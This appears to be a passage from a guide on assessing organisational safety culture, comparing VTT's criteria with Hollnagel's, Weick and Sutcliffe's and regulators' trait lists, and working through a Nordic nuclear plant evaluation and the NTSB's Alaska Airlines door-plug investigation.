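The VTT researchers used similar reasoning to derive criteria for an organisation as a whole. According to Oedewald and colleagues, controlling any organisation requires an objective and people willing to keep to it. They must be able to see the organisation's current state and have some means of changing it. Managers also need a model of how the organisation works, which they can use to look ahead.

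From this list the researchers work out what an organisation needs if safety is part of its objective:

- People must genuinely value safety, or it will not really be part of the objective.
- They must understand safety as something complex, or their model of the organisation will be wrong.
- They must understand the hazards and the demands of the work, or they will not know what to observe.
- The organisation must be mindful, meaning alert to the possibility that its knowledge is incomplete, or it will not anticipate new risks.
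- People must take responsibility for the whole system, or they will not make the effort to keep it safe.
- The work must be manageable, because managers cannot control a plant whose staff cannot control their own jobs.

This argument is reasonable, but it is not a proof. A plant manager might keep every reading within limits from fear of prosecution, without caring about safety. Oedewald and colleagues also say they developed the criteria through case studies in nuclear plants, hospitals and railways, and by comparing their observations with existing theories. The derivation is probably best read as an explanation of why these six things matter, and it does not settle whether there should be a seventh.

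The researchers describe what an assessor should expect to find at each end of the scale.

| Criterion | Good performance | Unacceptable performance |
|---|---|---|
| People genuinely value safety | Safety has a visible effect on decisions and daily work, and staff find it motivating to improve it | The organisation makes no organised effort on safety, or clearly puts every other goal first |
| People understand safety as complex | Staff know that safety takes constant effort, depends on many people and their tools, and is more than a low accident count | Nobody has a picture of what safety depends on, or the usual picture is badly oversimplified |
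| People understand the hazards | Staff at every level know the dangers in their own work and what the organisation's main task demands | Nobody has described the task and its hazards, or a clearly false idea of them is widespread |
| The organisation is mindful | Staff can admit uncertainty, and people keep looking for new ways in which things could go wrong | Staff may not express doubts, or may not question a practice without hard data against it |
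| People take responsibility for the whole | Staff act promptly on safety problems, even outside their own job descriptions | Responsibilities exist only to settle who is to blame, or people care only about their own tasks |
| The work is manageable | Staff have the time, skills, colleagues and tools they need, and can handle unusual situations without chaos | Managers have not worked out what the work requires, or got it badly wrong, and staff lurch from one emergency to the next |

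Some of these descriptions are stricter than they look. By the VTT standard, a firm that requires staff to have data before they raise a concern is unacceptable on mindfulness, even if its engineers are otherwise first-rate. Many engineering firms are proud that nobody there changes a procedure without data. But a technician who thinks a pump sounds wrong has no data, and a rule that she must have some before speaking will keep her quiet until the pump fails.

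The standard for valuing safety is also demanding, and more open to dispute. Oedewald and colleagues give a poor rating to an organisation that cares about safety only as a way to justify production. The example of the chief executive with a 1 in 200 chance of seeing an accident is a good answer to the objection that a company's motives don't matter as long as its reactor is safe. A company that protects its plant only when it pays to do so is likely to stop when money is short.

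Some parts of understanding safety as "complex" are easy to test, although the criterion sounds vague. An assessor can check whether staff can explain how their own job affects the safety of the plant, and whether the organisation distinguishes between kinds of safety. For example, protecting workers from injury, protecting the public from a release and protecting computers from intruders each need different safeguards.

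An average should not hide a weak result on one criterion. Reiman and Oedewald imagine staff who are well trained, highly motivated and personally committed to safety, but overworked. They ask whether an assessor should average the scores or write a judgement that warns about the effects of stress, and say that there is no strict answer. Oedewald, Gotcheva and colleagues (2015) are firmer in the later VTT account, *Safety culture and organisational resilience in the nuclear industry*. They hold that one poorly met criterion significantly impairs an organisation's potential for safety, and that an organisation whose culture clearly works against some of the criteria should not operate high-hazard systems at all. Their rule is better because an average score would have hidden the neglect at the ammonia tank.

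### Criteria and the functions that support them

Managers cannot order staff to value safety or to understand a hazard. They can change how the organisation trains people, plans work and chooses contractors. VTT's DISC model (Design for Integrated Safety Culture) therefore surrounds the six criteria with a ring of organisational functions that help an organisation to meet them. The 2015 version has ten:

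- safety management and leadership
- supervisors' support for safety
- hazard control
- proactive safety development
- competence management
- management of working conditions
- management of work processes
- management of change
- management of contractors and other third parties
- strategic management

Assessors can easily mistake a function for a criterion, because functions are better documented. A training department, a course on chemical hazards and a full attendance register show that a company has the function of competence management. The criterion is whether staff understand the hazards, and to judge that, the assessor has to ask a few of them what would happen if two particular tanks leaked at once. Oedewald and colleagues observe that audits of safety management usually look at structures and processes and miss other kinds of criteria. Functions are more useful once the assessor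 has found a weakness, because they suggest what the organisation could change.

### Sorting the criteria under three capacities

VTT sorts its six criteria into three groups. Valuing safety, being mindful and taking responsibility belong to mindset. The two criteria about safety and hazards belong to understanding, and manageable work belongs to organisational systems and structures.

Sorting the criteria by control, understanding and awareness gives a different result. This grouping is not VTT's, and no source cited here proposes it.

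| Capacity | VTT criteria | What the assessor must add |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People value safety, take responsibility for the whole and have manageable work | Whether limits exist, whether people can see the margin, and whether they can act in time |
| Understanding | People understand safety as complex and understand the hazards | Whether the organisation's list of hazards is right |
| Awareness | The organisation is mindful | Which warnings would actually interrupt a decision maker |

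The main reason for regrouping them is that VTT's "mindset" combines caring about safety with noticing danger. The lifeguards at the swimming pool cared a great deal about safety but treated two identical blue drums as a joke. An assessor who reports a weak mindset there may prompt a poster campaign about commitment, when the pool needs a way to report near-misses.

Classing responsibility and a genuine regard for safety as criteria for control is more debatable. They belong there because a limit has no effect if nobody will stop work when the plant reaches it. The regrouping also shows that none of the six criteria explicitly requires an organisation to set limits or measure how close it is to them. Rasmussen and Svedung's questions cover this, so an assessor should use them together with the VTT criteria.

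### What other sets of criteria add

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2010), in *Resilience Engineering*, starts from what an organisation does when conditions change. He names four abilities it must have: responding to events, monitoring developments that could become threats, learning from the past and anticipating what may happen later. The right balance depends on the work. A fire brigade needs above all to respond, while a business may need more to anticipate. But an organisation that lacks any of the four is not resilient, even if it excels at the others.

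Hollnagel's (2017) questions about responding are more concrete than anything in the VTT criteria. An assessor asks which events the organisation has prepared for, how it chose them and when it last revised the list. She asks what triggers a response, how soon the full response is available and how long staff can keep it up. She also asks how many people and how much equipment the organisation reserves for it, how it checks that they are ready, and what conditions must be met before normal work resumes. A company that claims it can shut down a plant in an emergency should be able to answer all of these. Hollnagel's questions about monitoring cover the delay between taking a measurement and interpreting it. If a laboratory takes three weeks to analyse a sample, the plant manager is working from information that is three weeks old.

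Hollnagel's four abilities barely cover motive. He defines resilience as the ability to adjust to "sustain required operations" under expected and unexpected conditions. A company that keeps production going through every breakdown might score well, even though the safe response is sometimes to stop. The four abilities also do not directly include knowledge of how the technology causes harm.

The questions also need adapting. *RAG*, a chapter on Hollnagel's assessment grid in the book *Safety-II in Practice*, says they are a basis for developing specific questions and should not be used off the shelf. *Using the resilience assessment grid*, which describes a version for hospitals, calls the original questions high-level and abstract. When researchers tried the grid with nuclear plant operators, the operators believed that their procedures covered any anomaly and were reluctant to discuss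 how they would improvise. The researchers therefore had to rewrite the questions around a class of anomalies that could lead to a severe accident. The operators' reluctance was also useful evidence about how mindful the plant was.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations handle surprises, built on the Berkeley group's research into high-reliability organisations. They identified five marks of what they call mindful organising:

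- **Preoccupation with failure:** people treat a small anomaly as a possible symptom of something wrong with the system.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they resist the first convenient explanation and look for other views.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep track of what is happening in the actual work, including whether safeguards still function.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they expect errors and practise containing and recovering from them.
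- **Deference to expertise:** in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever her rank.

This set is the best for judging awareness. Staff preoccupied with failure would have reported the blue drums the first time. An assessor can also check for deference to expertise by looking in the records of past emergencies for who made the decisions and what they knew. But the five marks mostly concern attention, and do not specify what people should attend to. They also barely cover whether the organisation has enough staff or has set limits for its plant.

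Nuclear regulators and industry bodies prefer lists of traits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists nine: leaders' values and actions, finding and fixing problems, personal accountability, work processes, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns, communication, a respectful workplace and a questioning attitude. *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, from INPO, the American nuclear industry's own standards body, aligned the industry's terms with the regulator's. The IAEA worked with regulators and industry bodies to bring the many existing lists together in *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document rather than an official publication. The IAEA says the model describes traits and attributes observed where safety culture is strong, with examples of good behaviour.

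Such examples make it easier for different assessors to look for the same things. The lists also cover whether staff can raise a concern without suffering for it, and do so better than the other sets. Their weakness is how they define a trait. Paks II, a Hungarian company building new reactors, takes its list from the World Association of Nuclear Operators and defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasises safety over competing priorities. People can consistently put safety first and still be mistaken about what is dangerous. Oedewald and colleagues similarly criticise most models of safety culture and safety management for leaving out an understanding of the hazards.

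It is also unclear how many separate things the traits describe. *Traits, Characteristics, Principles, Components or Attributes of Safety Culture*, a set of slides on the American regulator's website, argues from theory and questionnaire research that safety culture has several dimensions. But when researchers tested an older IAEA model with five dimensions, partly on 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant, a single dimension fitted the data better. Staff who are happy with their employer may give it good marks for everything. An assessor should therefore be cautious about counting high survey scores on five traits as five pieces of evidence.

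### Excellent procedures for the wrong hazard

Consider a flour mill that has had no serious injury for eight years. Its procedures for machine guards, forklifts and maintenance are excellent, and staff follow them. Anyone may stop a machine, supervisors discuss every near-miss the same day, and the manager once turned down a large order because the night shift was too tired.

Flour dust in the air can explode. A small blast in a duct can shake loose the dust that has settled on the beams overhead, and that dust can feed a second blast that destroys the building. Everyone at the mill thinks of dust as a hygiene problem, so they sweep the floor twice a day but don't look at the beams.

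The mill would do well on all nine of the American regulator's traits. It would also meet most of Rasmussen and Svedung's criteria, because it has clear limits for its machines, measures its performance against them and acts quickly. Its control loop works perfectly but protects people from the wrong hazard. An assessor using Hollnagel's questions would be more likely to discover this if she asked how the mill chose the events it prepares for, because she would learn that it prepares for the injuries it used to have.

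The mill is unacceptable under the VTT criteria because its staff widely share a clearly false idea of the hazards. It does very well on responsibility and manageable work, and its staff sincerely value safety, but these strengths don't make up for that misunderstanding. If the 2015 rule applies, it correctly implies that the mill should stop until someone has dealt with the dust.

But the assessor will reach it only if she already knows that flour explodes. Otherwise, she will interview twenty people who all describe the same hazards clearly and confidently, and she may well rate their understanding as very good. A questionnaire is unlikely to help. In a trial at a Nordic nuclear plant, Oedewald and colleagues asked staff to rate how likely and how significant 11 risk factors were, but the answers varied too little to be informative. They say that VTT's survey leaves out the two criteria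 on understanding because it is hard to devise a scale that measures such knowledge reliably. The criterion most likely to reveal the mill's problem is therefore one of the hardest to assess with a questionnaire, the cheapest method.

Some questionnaires would make the mistake worse by giving the mill top marks. Oedewald and colleagues warn in their guidebook that certain surveys sold as measures of safety culture were developed for occupational safety and emphasise protective equipment and tidiness.

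The best remedy is for the assessor to make her own list of hazards, with help from someone outside the company who knows the technology, before she reads the company's list. She can then compare the two and ask about every difference. She should pay most attention to hazards that the company has considered and dismissed. Reiman and Oedewald cite the safety specialist Fred Manuele, who argues that audits pay too little attention to unlikely events with severe consequences. They add that finding such events requires analysing hazards that the organisation initially considers insignificant.

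A known hazard can also escape attention. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Reiman and Oedewald, drawing on Diane Vaughan's research, explain that engineers found a different cause each time and, when flights without erosion followed, concluded that they had solved the problem. NASA's pre-launch review procedure made this worse. It required project managers to report to the most senior levels only changes from previous understanding or practice, and a recurring fault no longer counted as a change. Members of the booster team later told Vaughan that "we followed every procedure", which was partly why they had been confident.

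A question about awareness would have helped in the Challenger case: how would someone with the power to stop a launch find out about a fault that everyone has got used to? An independent list of hazards would not have helped much, since NASA already knew about the seals.

### The theory behind the criteria

Each of these sets of criteria rests on a theory of what makes organisations safe, and nobody has proved any of the theories. A company that fails an evaluation could fairly complain that the assessor has measured how well it fits her beliefs. Reiman and Oedewald concede that few theories of how people behave in organisations are widely accepted and scientifically validated.

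Reiman and Oedewald reply that an assessor cannot avoid having a theory, and they call the evaluator with no preconceptions a myth. Someone who walks round a plant "with an open mind" will still notice some things and ignore others because of what she believes about accidents. As an example, they cite research by Steele and Pariès on beliefs about safety in aviation, such as that following procedures guarantees safety, or that taking people out of a system always makes it safer. These beliefs are false or hold only under certain conditions, but many people in the industry take them for granted without realising that anyone could dispute them. An assessor who writes her beliefs down at least gives others the chance to dispute them. Oedewald and colleagues add a practical reason for writing beliefs down, which is that evaluations sometimes produce confusing findings because team members have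 different assumptions and have never compared them.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who would rather have no criteria, but it does not show that VTT's criteria are right, because writing down a bad theory does not improve it. The assessment can also be circular. Reiman and Oedewald acknowledge that the assessor's theory determines what she counts as evidence, so she may never collect the facts that would prove her wrong.

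She can reduce this danger by using criteria from people who disagree. Reiman and Oedewald note that an evaluation from a single perspective may be more consistent but may miss something crucial. At the flour mill, an assessor who used only a list of traits would have been consistent but wrong. She can also write beside each criterion why she thinks it matters and what would change her mind. For the criterion of manageable work, she might write: "Overworked staff skip checks. If the records and my own spot checks show that nobody skipped any during the busiest three months, I will give this less weight."

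## Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

Two assessors who use the same criteria can still reach different verdicts on the same plant, because they talk to different people or disagree about how much a complaint matters. Oedewald and colleagues try to limit this by dividing an evaluation into five steps:

1. Plan the evaluation and settle the criteria.
2. Choose methods and collect evidence.
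3. Organise and analyse the evidence.
4. Interpret it, by judging the organisation against each criterion.
5. Report the verdict and any recommendations.

Assessors often have to go back a step, for instance when the analysis shows they need more interviews. In the researchers' experience, most difficulties arise in the first and fourth steps. Some teams skip the fourth step and deliver a list of separate findings, which gives managers only a vague idea of the state of their organisation.

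The researchers tried the procedure at one unit of a Nordic nuclear plant between February and November 2010. A team of three read the plant's documents, interviewed 12 people, surveyed the staff, walked round the site and presented early findings at a seminar.

### Planning the evaluation

At the first meeting, the plant's managers and safety experts wanted to know whether their safety culture programme was on the right track. The team chose to ask how well the plant met each of the six VTT criteria, a question it could answer with evidence.

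Some evaluations have a harder aim, such as deciding whether an organisation is safe enough, and Oedewald and colleagues insist that the team must then give a clear answer. The Nordic team never had to say whether the plant should keep running. A regulator basing a licensing decision on someone else's evaluation should therefore check which question the evaluators were trying to answer.

The organisation must also decide whether its own people should carry out the evaluation. Reiman and Oedewald point out that an insider has a boss to please and may have to criticise her friends' work. She also tends to share her colleagues' blind spots. An outsider avoids most of these problems but has to earn the staff's trust, and may not understand what she sees. Staff will not necessarily trust an insider more, because departments in the same company can be suspicious of each other.

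The Nordic team consisted of three outside psychologists. Two had worked on projects in the nuclear industry for more than ten years and the other for three. Oedewald and colleagues defend this kind of team by arguing that few people in the industry know how to interpret what staff say about their work. But psychologists depend on others for technical knowledge, and at the flour mill they would have needed someone to tell them that the dust could explode. The IAEA's 2016 guide to self-assessment recommends a larger team, typically 8 to 12 people, who between them know operations, maintenance, engineering and the social sciences. Such a team costs more but is more likely to notice when everyone at a plant is wrong about the technology.

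Outsiders also need a contact person at the plant, who may have to spend a few days to a couple of weeks helping them. The Nordic contact found documents, arranged a tour, commented on the survey questions, encouraged colleagues to reply and sorted the staff into groups for the analysis. The team could hardly have managed without him, but each of these tasks also gave the plant some influence over the evidence.

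Teams often make the mistake of starting interviews before they have agreed what would count as good or bad. Before the first interview, a team should write a description of each criterion and instructions for choosing a rating, like those the Nordic team used. If it writes them later, it can easily word them to fit an opinion it has already formed.

### Choosing whom to interview

The team interviewed managers, control room staff, maintenance technicians, foremen and quality engineers. It chose the departments and the managers, and the contact person and heads of department chose everyone else. The team asked them to cover different groups and not to favour any type of person, whether quiet or talkative, positive or critical. Oedewald and colleagues especially warn against leaving out critics, who have often thought carefully about how the organisation works.

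These instructions were sensible, but the team could not enforce them. A head of maintenance could send a cheerful foreman instead of an angry one and truthfully say that the cheerful one was free that afternoon. Staff who know their boss picked them may also be more careful about what they say.

The NRC's procedure for assessing safety culture at a troubled plant (2025) removes most of this choice. Assessors draw names at random from each group's staff list. They aim to interview about 10% of workers and supervisors in most groups, and about 20% in the groups closest to the problem that prompted the inspection. They also interview every department head and all the managers above them. If a substitute turns up for a group interview, the assessors ask why. They send away any supervisor who joins a session for ordinary staff.

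In *Safety Management Characteristics Reflected in Interviews at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants*, Salo (2007) let contacts at two plants choose the nine interviewees. Most were managers, and two were the contacts themselves. This was a reasonable way to learn how experienced people think about managing safety, which was Salo's aim, but it would be a poor basis for a verdict on either plant.

The number of interviews also affects whether a team hears about a problem. The Nordic survey figures imply that the team invited about 238 people to reply, so its 12 interviewees were about 5% of them. If 24 of the 238 knew about a serious problem, 12 interviewees chosen at random would include none of those 24 about 27% of the time. Under the American 10% rule, the team would interview 24 people, and the chance of missing the problem would fall to about 7%. Both chances could be much higher if the heads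 of department avoid sending people who complain.

The Nordic team could have asked for a staff list and picked interviewees from it at random, with the contact person replacing only those who were away. Researchers can't demand a list as a regulator can, and they have to fit around shifts and holidays, but asking would have taken very little effort and random selection would have made the interviews much better evidence.

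### What each source can show

Oedewald and colleagues recommend at least two types of evidence, including interviews. Each type has a gap that another can partly fill.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | How managers intend the work to be done | Whether anyone does it that way |
| Interviews | How people reason, with examples from their work | How many others think the same |
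| Survey | How many staff share a perception, and which groups differ | Whether the perception is correct |
| Observation | What people do in the situations the assessor sees | What they do in an emergency or when nobody is watching |
| Feedback seminar | Whether staff recognise the findings, and how they take criticism | Whether everyone present has overlooked the same thing |

The Nordic team began with documents, including policies, organisation charts, annual safety reports, audits and investigations of past events. It examined how the plant described good performance and whether the documents neglected any criterion. The IAEA cautions that an organisation may write some documents mainly to satisfy outsiders, and these may not reflect how its people think or act.

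The team mostly avoided asking directly about the criteria, because a technician who is asked whether his organisation is mindful can easily guess the right answer. Instead, it asked interviewees what was demanding about their jobs and whether the plant's routines made it easy to do the work well. It asked directly only about understanding, with questions on how they would define nuclear safety and how their own work contributed to it. Two researchers attended each interview, compared first impressions afterwards and recorded everything on tape.

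Observation can reveal things that nobody would think to mention. The IAEA gives the example of a security officer who makes three maintenance workers take off their coats and go through the controls again, but lets senior managers through with their coats on. An assessor who saw this would learn something about how rank affects security checks at that plant, though a single incident proves little. The NRC therefore wants at least 25 observations in a week if observation is the main evidence on a trait, and accepts 15 if it only supplements other methods. The Nordic team observed the workplace while walking round the plant, but reported no comparable count.

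### Why a high survey score proves little

In June 2010 the team sent staff an online questionnaire with 68 statements and asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how well each described their work or organisation. The team received 124 replies, a response rate of 52%, and 16% of respondents were managers. Eighteen statements concerned people's own work: whether they felt in control of it, were motivated by safety and felt responsible for the plant, and how mindfully they worked. Others covered the plant's organisational functions, such as training and the management of change. The team also asked about job satisfaction to estimate how much it influenced the other answers.

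Oedewald and colleagues give the example of a survey in which the mean answer to "Management puts safety first" is 5.2 out of 6. From this score, the assessor can conclude only that staff view their managers very positively, given what they know and expect. It doesn't prove that managers put safety first, or even that safety has a higher priority at this company than at one that scores 3.3.

An assessor who compares plants only by how staff rate their managers can prefer the wrong one. At one plant, managers might quietly postpone repairs to meet production targets, while staff never hear about it and rate them 5.2. At another, managers might discuss every proposed delay openly and usually decide to do the repair at once. Staff there might rate them only 3.3, because they have heard a lot of arguments about money and have come to expect high standards.

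A mean can also hide disagreement. If 80% of staff answer 6 and 20% answer 2, the mean is again 5.2, and the unhappy 20% might be the whole maintenance department.

To find out whether managers put safety first, the assessor has to examine their decisions. She could look at the last ten times a repair conflicted with production and see which the managers chose. The NRC's assessors read the minutes of budget meetings and the rules for managers' bonuses, and sit in on meetings to see whether anyone rejects an option because of its risk. They do not run their own survey, but they check the quality of any the company has done.

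Assessors lose useful evidence if they leave out surveys altogether. In the Nordic survey, managers rated the plant's handling of change more highly than other groups did, especially the maintenance staff, and workloads seemed heavier in some branches of maintenance than in others. Twelve interviews could have suggested these differences but could not have shown how far they extended.

The response rate is a more serious worry. The IAEA warns that a rate below 70% can make the results less valid, and about 114 people at the Nordic plant did not reply. If the busiest staff were the least likely to reply, the survey would have made the work look more manageable than it was.

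The survey also measured understanding poorly. Besides the uninformative ratings of 11 risk factors, it had only a few single statements about understanding, such as "Safety can only be developed further by technical means". The team therefore had to judge the two criteria on understanding mostly from documents and a dozen interviews. A better test is to ask someone who has just finished a task, as the IAEA suggests, what the worst thing that could have gone wrong was and what he would have done about it. An assessor with her own list of hazards can then check his answer against it.

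### Analysing without deciding too early

The team listened to the tapes and recorded anything relevant to a criterion in a table. It confirmed statistically that the 18 statements about people's own work fell into the four intended groups, then averaged the answers within each group. It also compared departments, age groups and ranks, and found fairly similar views across the plant. Two researchers separately sorted the answers to an open question about what most needed improvement. For example, they counted a request for training on new systems before those systems came into use as evidence about both training and understanding of hazards.

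Sorting evidence by criterion from the start is efficient and quickly shows where evidence is missing. But it encourages assessors to judge the evidence while they are still collecting it. Reiman and Oedewald describe evaluators who "realise" very early what is wrong with an organisation, because it resembles others they have known, and then notice mainly what confirms their opinion.

The IAEA's guide separates description from judgement to prevent this. Assessors first work out what each method shows on its own, then look for patterns across methods, and only then compare the result with a standard. If a manager dismisses a safety concern in a meeting, the observer should note how others reacted, ask whether it has happened before and look for any effect on later decisions before she records a bad attitude. This is slower, and no observer can keep her opinions out entirely, but it is worth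 the effort for any finding that could determine the verdict.

Assessors usually check a finding by triangulation. The NRC requires at least two methods for each trait, and at least two assessors who collect information independently.

Triangulation helps only if the sources are unlikely to share the same error. At the flour mill, the safety manual treats dust as a hygiene problem rather than an explosion risk, the trainer teaches from the manual, and staff repeat the trainer's account in interviews and surveys. The assessor would find that all three sources agree, but they would all be wrong for the same reason. To test the mill's understanding, she needs a source that doesn't depend on the manual, such as an explosion expert or the accident records of other mills.

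In September 2010 the Nordic team presented its preliminary results at a seminar attended by people from every staff group, who could comment aloud or on paper. An extended group of managers met straight afterwards to discuss what to do. Oedewald and colleagues report that both meetings confirmed and clarified their interpretations. This is good evidence that the team understood what people told them, but weaker evidence that they were right about the plant, since staff cannot point out a hazard that none of them knows about. An organisation's reaction to bad news is also evidence, because one that argues with every criticism is probably not very mindful.

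### From findings to ratings

The fourth step uses a table with a row for each of the six criteria and a column for each of three kinds of evidence: the organisation's structures and systems, what staff think and feel, and social norms and practices. A final column holds the overall judgement. An organisation fully meets a criterion only if its documents, its actual practice and its people's thinking all meet it, and the social climate makes this believable.

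Two rows for the swimming pool, with some invented details, show how the table works.

| Criterion | Structures and systems | What staff think and feel | Norms and practices | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation is mindful | The rules tell staff to write near-misses in an incident book | Lifeguards consider themselves alert | Staff tell near-misses as funny stories and write none down | Quite poor |
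| The work is manageable | The rota leaves time for a water test every two hours | Most lifeguards can cope, but the late shift feels rushed | Staff help each other and do the tests on time | Quite good |

The four possible ratings are very good, quite good, quite poor and unacceptable. Oedewald and colleagues left out a neutral midpoint because they wanted every judgement to be clearly positive or negative. This prevents a nervous assessor from rating everything "average", but it also means that two nearly identical plants can be rated "quite good" and "quite poor". When a case is close, the assessor should note that beside the rating.

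The rules for contradictory evidence often decide which side of the line a criterion falls on. The guidebook distinguishes three situations:

- **Groups differ.** Control room staff feel responsible for the whole plant, while the finance department feels responsible only for its own work. If the prevailing practice is good, the rating is "quite good".
- **Kinds of evidence conflict.** The policy tells everyone to report even the smallest concern immediately, but in one department only supervisors can use the reporting system, and they discuss incidents with staff twice a month. The rating is "quite poor", because staff face a double standard and managers cannot predict what they will do.
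- **People mean different things by the same word.** Everyone believes in "responsibility", but some take it to mean strict obedience to the rules and others take it to mean using their initiative. If this confusion is widespread, the rating is again "quite poor".

The guidebook allows an exception for organisations that are changing their practices, as long as the change is short. It also treats some disagreement as healthy. If the evidence contains no contradictions, the assessor may have spoken to too few people or asked questions that were too crude.

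The second rule can give an organisation a worse rating simply because someone studied it more thoroughly, since an assessor who collects more kinds of evidence will usually find more conflicts. Before applying the rule, she should make sure that the conflict is in the organisation and not the result of a badly worded question or a low response rate.

Sometimes only one person reports something very serious, such as a falsified document or an accident scenario that the plant has neglected. Oedewald and colleagues hold that a single finding of this kind can carry weight in the final evaluation. The NRC tells its assessors to disregard what a single interviewee says unless another source confirms it, but it handles any claim of wrongdoing separately, as an allegation. The best course is to combine these approaches by starting an investigation the same day, without treating the claim as sufficient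 evidence of what the organisation is generally like.

Two of the researchers rated the plant separately and, according to the guidebook, reached "very similar results". They gave no statistic, so a reader cannot tell whether the two agreed on all six criteria or on four. They had also worked together for years, and the team had discussed the interviews as it went along. Their agreement shows that two like-minded people can apply the rules consistently, but it is weak evidence that someone outside the team would reach the same conclusions from the same material.

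### When the interviews were worse than the survey

The hardest case at the plant was whether the work was manageable. The team suspected from interviews that it was barely manageable in some departments, but the survey results were much more positive. Staff felt somewhat in control of their work, with a mean score above 3.5, the middle of the scale.

Both may have been right. Suppose 30 of the 124 respondents worked in the overstretched departments and gave an average score of 2.5, while the other 94 gave an average of 4.3. The overall mean would be about 3.9, well above the middle of the scale, even though about a quarter of respondents were struggling. The groups would then differ, and the first rule would give "quite good".

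Or the sources may really conflict. The interviews covered routines and resources, while the survey measured whether people felt in control. A technician who works through his lunch break to finish his checks may feel in control and still not have enough time for the job. The second rule would then give "quite poor".

The assessor can tell which rule applies by checking the survey scores of the departments that sounded worst in the interviews. If their scores are low too, the groups differ. If their scores are high, she should go back and ask people there how they get everything done.

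Even when applying the first rule, assessors should not let a good average hide problems in a safety-critical department. If the 30 struggling people maintain the reactor's emergency cooling, the other 94 doing well does not offset the risk. According to the guidebook, assessors should consider what each contradiction means for safety. They should do this before counting the people on each side.

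The survey result is also close to the written description of "quite poor", which includes staff who report mild or moderate difficulty in controlling their tasks. So the survey was milder than the interviews, but it was not strong evidence that the work was manageable. Oedewald and colleagues do not publish the rating for this criterion, but their summary for the plant describes "major challenges" in its work systems, including routines, instructions and resources for safety-critical tasks. This more cautious reading of the evidence is probably right, given how many people did not reply to the survey.

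### Reporting the verdict

The team gave the plant's managers its rating for each criterion, with the main reasons underneath. No rating was unacceptable. The plant was strongest on mindset, meaning that staff valued safety, felt responsible for the plant and worked fairly mindfully. It was weaker on understanding, because people had no clear picture of the main safety issues. It also had serious problems with the organisation of work.

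The plant was putting most of its improvement effort into mindset, its strongest area. The team warned that these efforts could not have their full effect unless the plant also fixed its working practices and the conditions behind them. A technician who already cares about safety but has too little time for his checks does not need another talk about why safety matters. The warning helped answer the managers' original question about whether they were on the right track. If the team had only surveyed attitudes, the managers would probably have learned only that things were going well.

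The finding about work systems has better support than the one about understanding. It drew on interviews and is compatible with the survey, but the team had no good survey measure of understanding. The plant would have been wise to test the finding about understanding further before acting on it, for example by asking staff to talk through a few accident scenarios.

Managers usually like a simple picture, so Oedewald and colleagues gave them a triangle with mindset, understanding and work systems at its corners, which they admit was a rough simplification. They warn that a score or a traffic-light rating hides the reasons for a judgement and can make it less credible. Assessors make the opposite mistake when they hand over a long list of defects without saying which ones matter, because the organisation then fixes the easy ones. The IAEA tells assessors to raise dangerous conditions immediately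 with the people involved and their managers, without waiting for the report.

The team deliberately kept its recommendations general and left the plant to work out the details. The managers later asked for a meeting to check that they had understood the recommendations, and the team was satisfied with their plans. People are more likely to carry out a plan they wrote themselves, and a demand for quick, measurable actions can lead an organisation to avoid slow but important changes. But a general recommendation is hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know which specific action it requires. For example, "Make work routines manageable" could mean hiring ten technicians or rewriting a form.

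A follow-up can show whether anything has changed. The IAEA recommends checking progress on the action plan after 6 to 18 months, while Oedewald and colleagues would leave more than a year between full evaluations. They also suggest judging a change by different measures from those used to drive it. A plant might count overtime hours in order to reduce them, but the count could fall because staff stop recording overtime. The plant should also ask staff whether they now feel in control of their work.

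## How accident investigators judge an organisation

The Nordic team judged a plant that was running normally, so it had to guess which weaknesses might one day cause harm. Accident investigators already know that something went wrong, but they have to show that a broken part is evidence about the organisation as a whole, and that they are not generalising too far from one accident.

A careful investigation gets from the part to the organisation in five steps:

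1. Establish the physical cause and build a timeline of what led to it.
2. Find out who knew what, and when.
3. Ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time.
4. Test whether the same pattern appears in other decisions.
5. Only then generalise about the organisation.

Rasmussen and Svedung explain why an investigation proves little if it stops at the second step, once it has found that somebody broke a rule. People who write a rule usually think about one task in isolation, while the worker has several to do at once. Civil servants can even strike by following their rules exactly. After almost any accident, an investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule by working as everybody did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in 2003 on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, similarly complained that investigations too often blame only the last step in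 a complex process.

### Four missing bolts

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) went through all five steps in its investigation *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as the airplane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a door-sized panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Boeing had delivered the airplane about three months earlier.

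Four bolts should stop the plug from sliding upwards out of its fittings. Investigators recovered the plug but none of the bolts. The bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if they had been there when the plug moved, but faint washer outlines showed that someone had once fitted the bolts. The fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had records of installing them in July 2023. Somebody must therefore have taken them out at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and not put them back.

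The investigators built the timeline from production records, emails, text messages, timecards and badge logs.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Boeing staff find five faulty rivets next to the plug |
| 6 September | A Spirit contractor records that he has replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector finds them "just painted over" |
| 17 September | The problem reaches the third tier of management, and a note in the shared log warns that any removal needs a written record first |
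| 18 September | Someone opens the plug without creating that record |
| 19 September | Someone on the evening shift closes the plug, and a photograph taken for another purpose shows no bolts in the three places visible |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the job from the paperwork, without looking at the airplane |

Boeing's staff had to create a removal record whenever they disturbed finished work. It listed the steps for restoring the part and the inspections that had to follow. Because this record was missing, the inspector on 20 September had no reason to suspect that anyone had opened the plug. She confirmed that her colleagues had signed for the rivets.

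The second step then stalled. Investigators interviewed 17 people from Boeing's production line and took statements from many more, but nobody admitted to knowing who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

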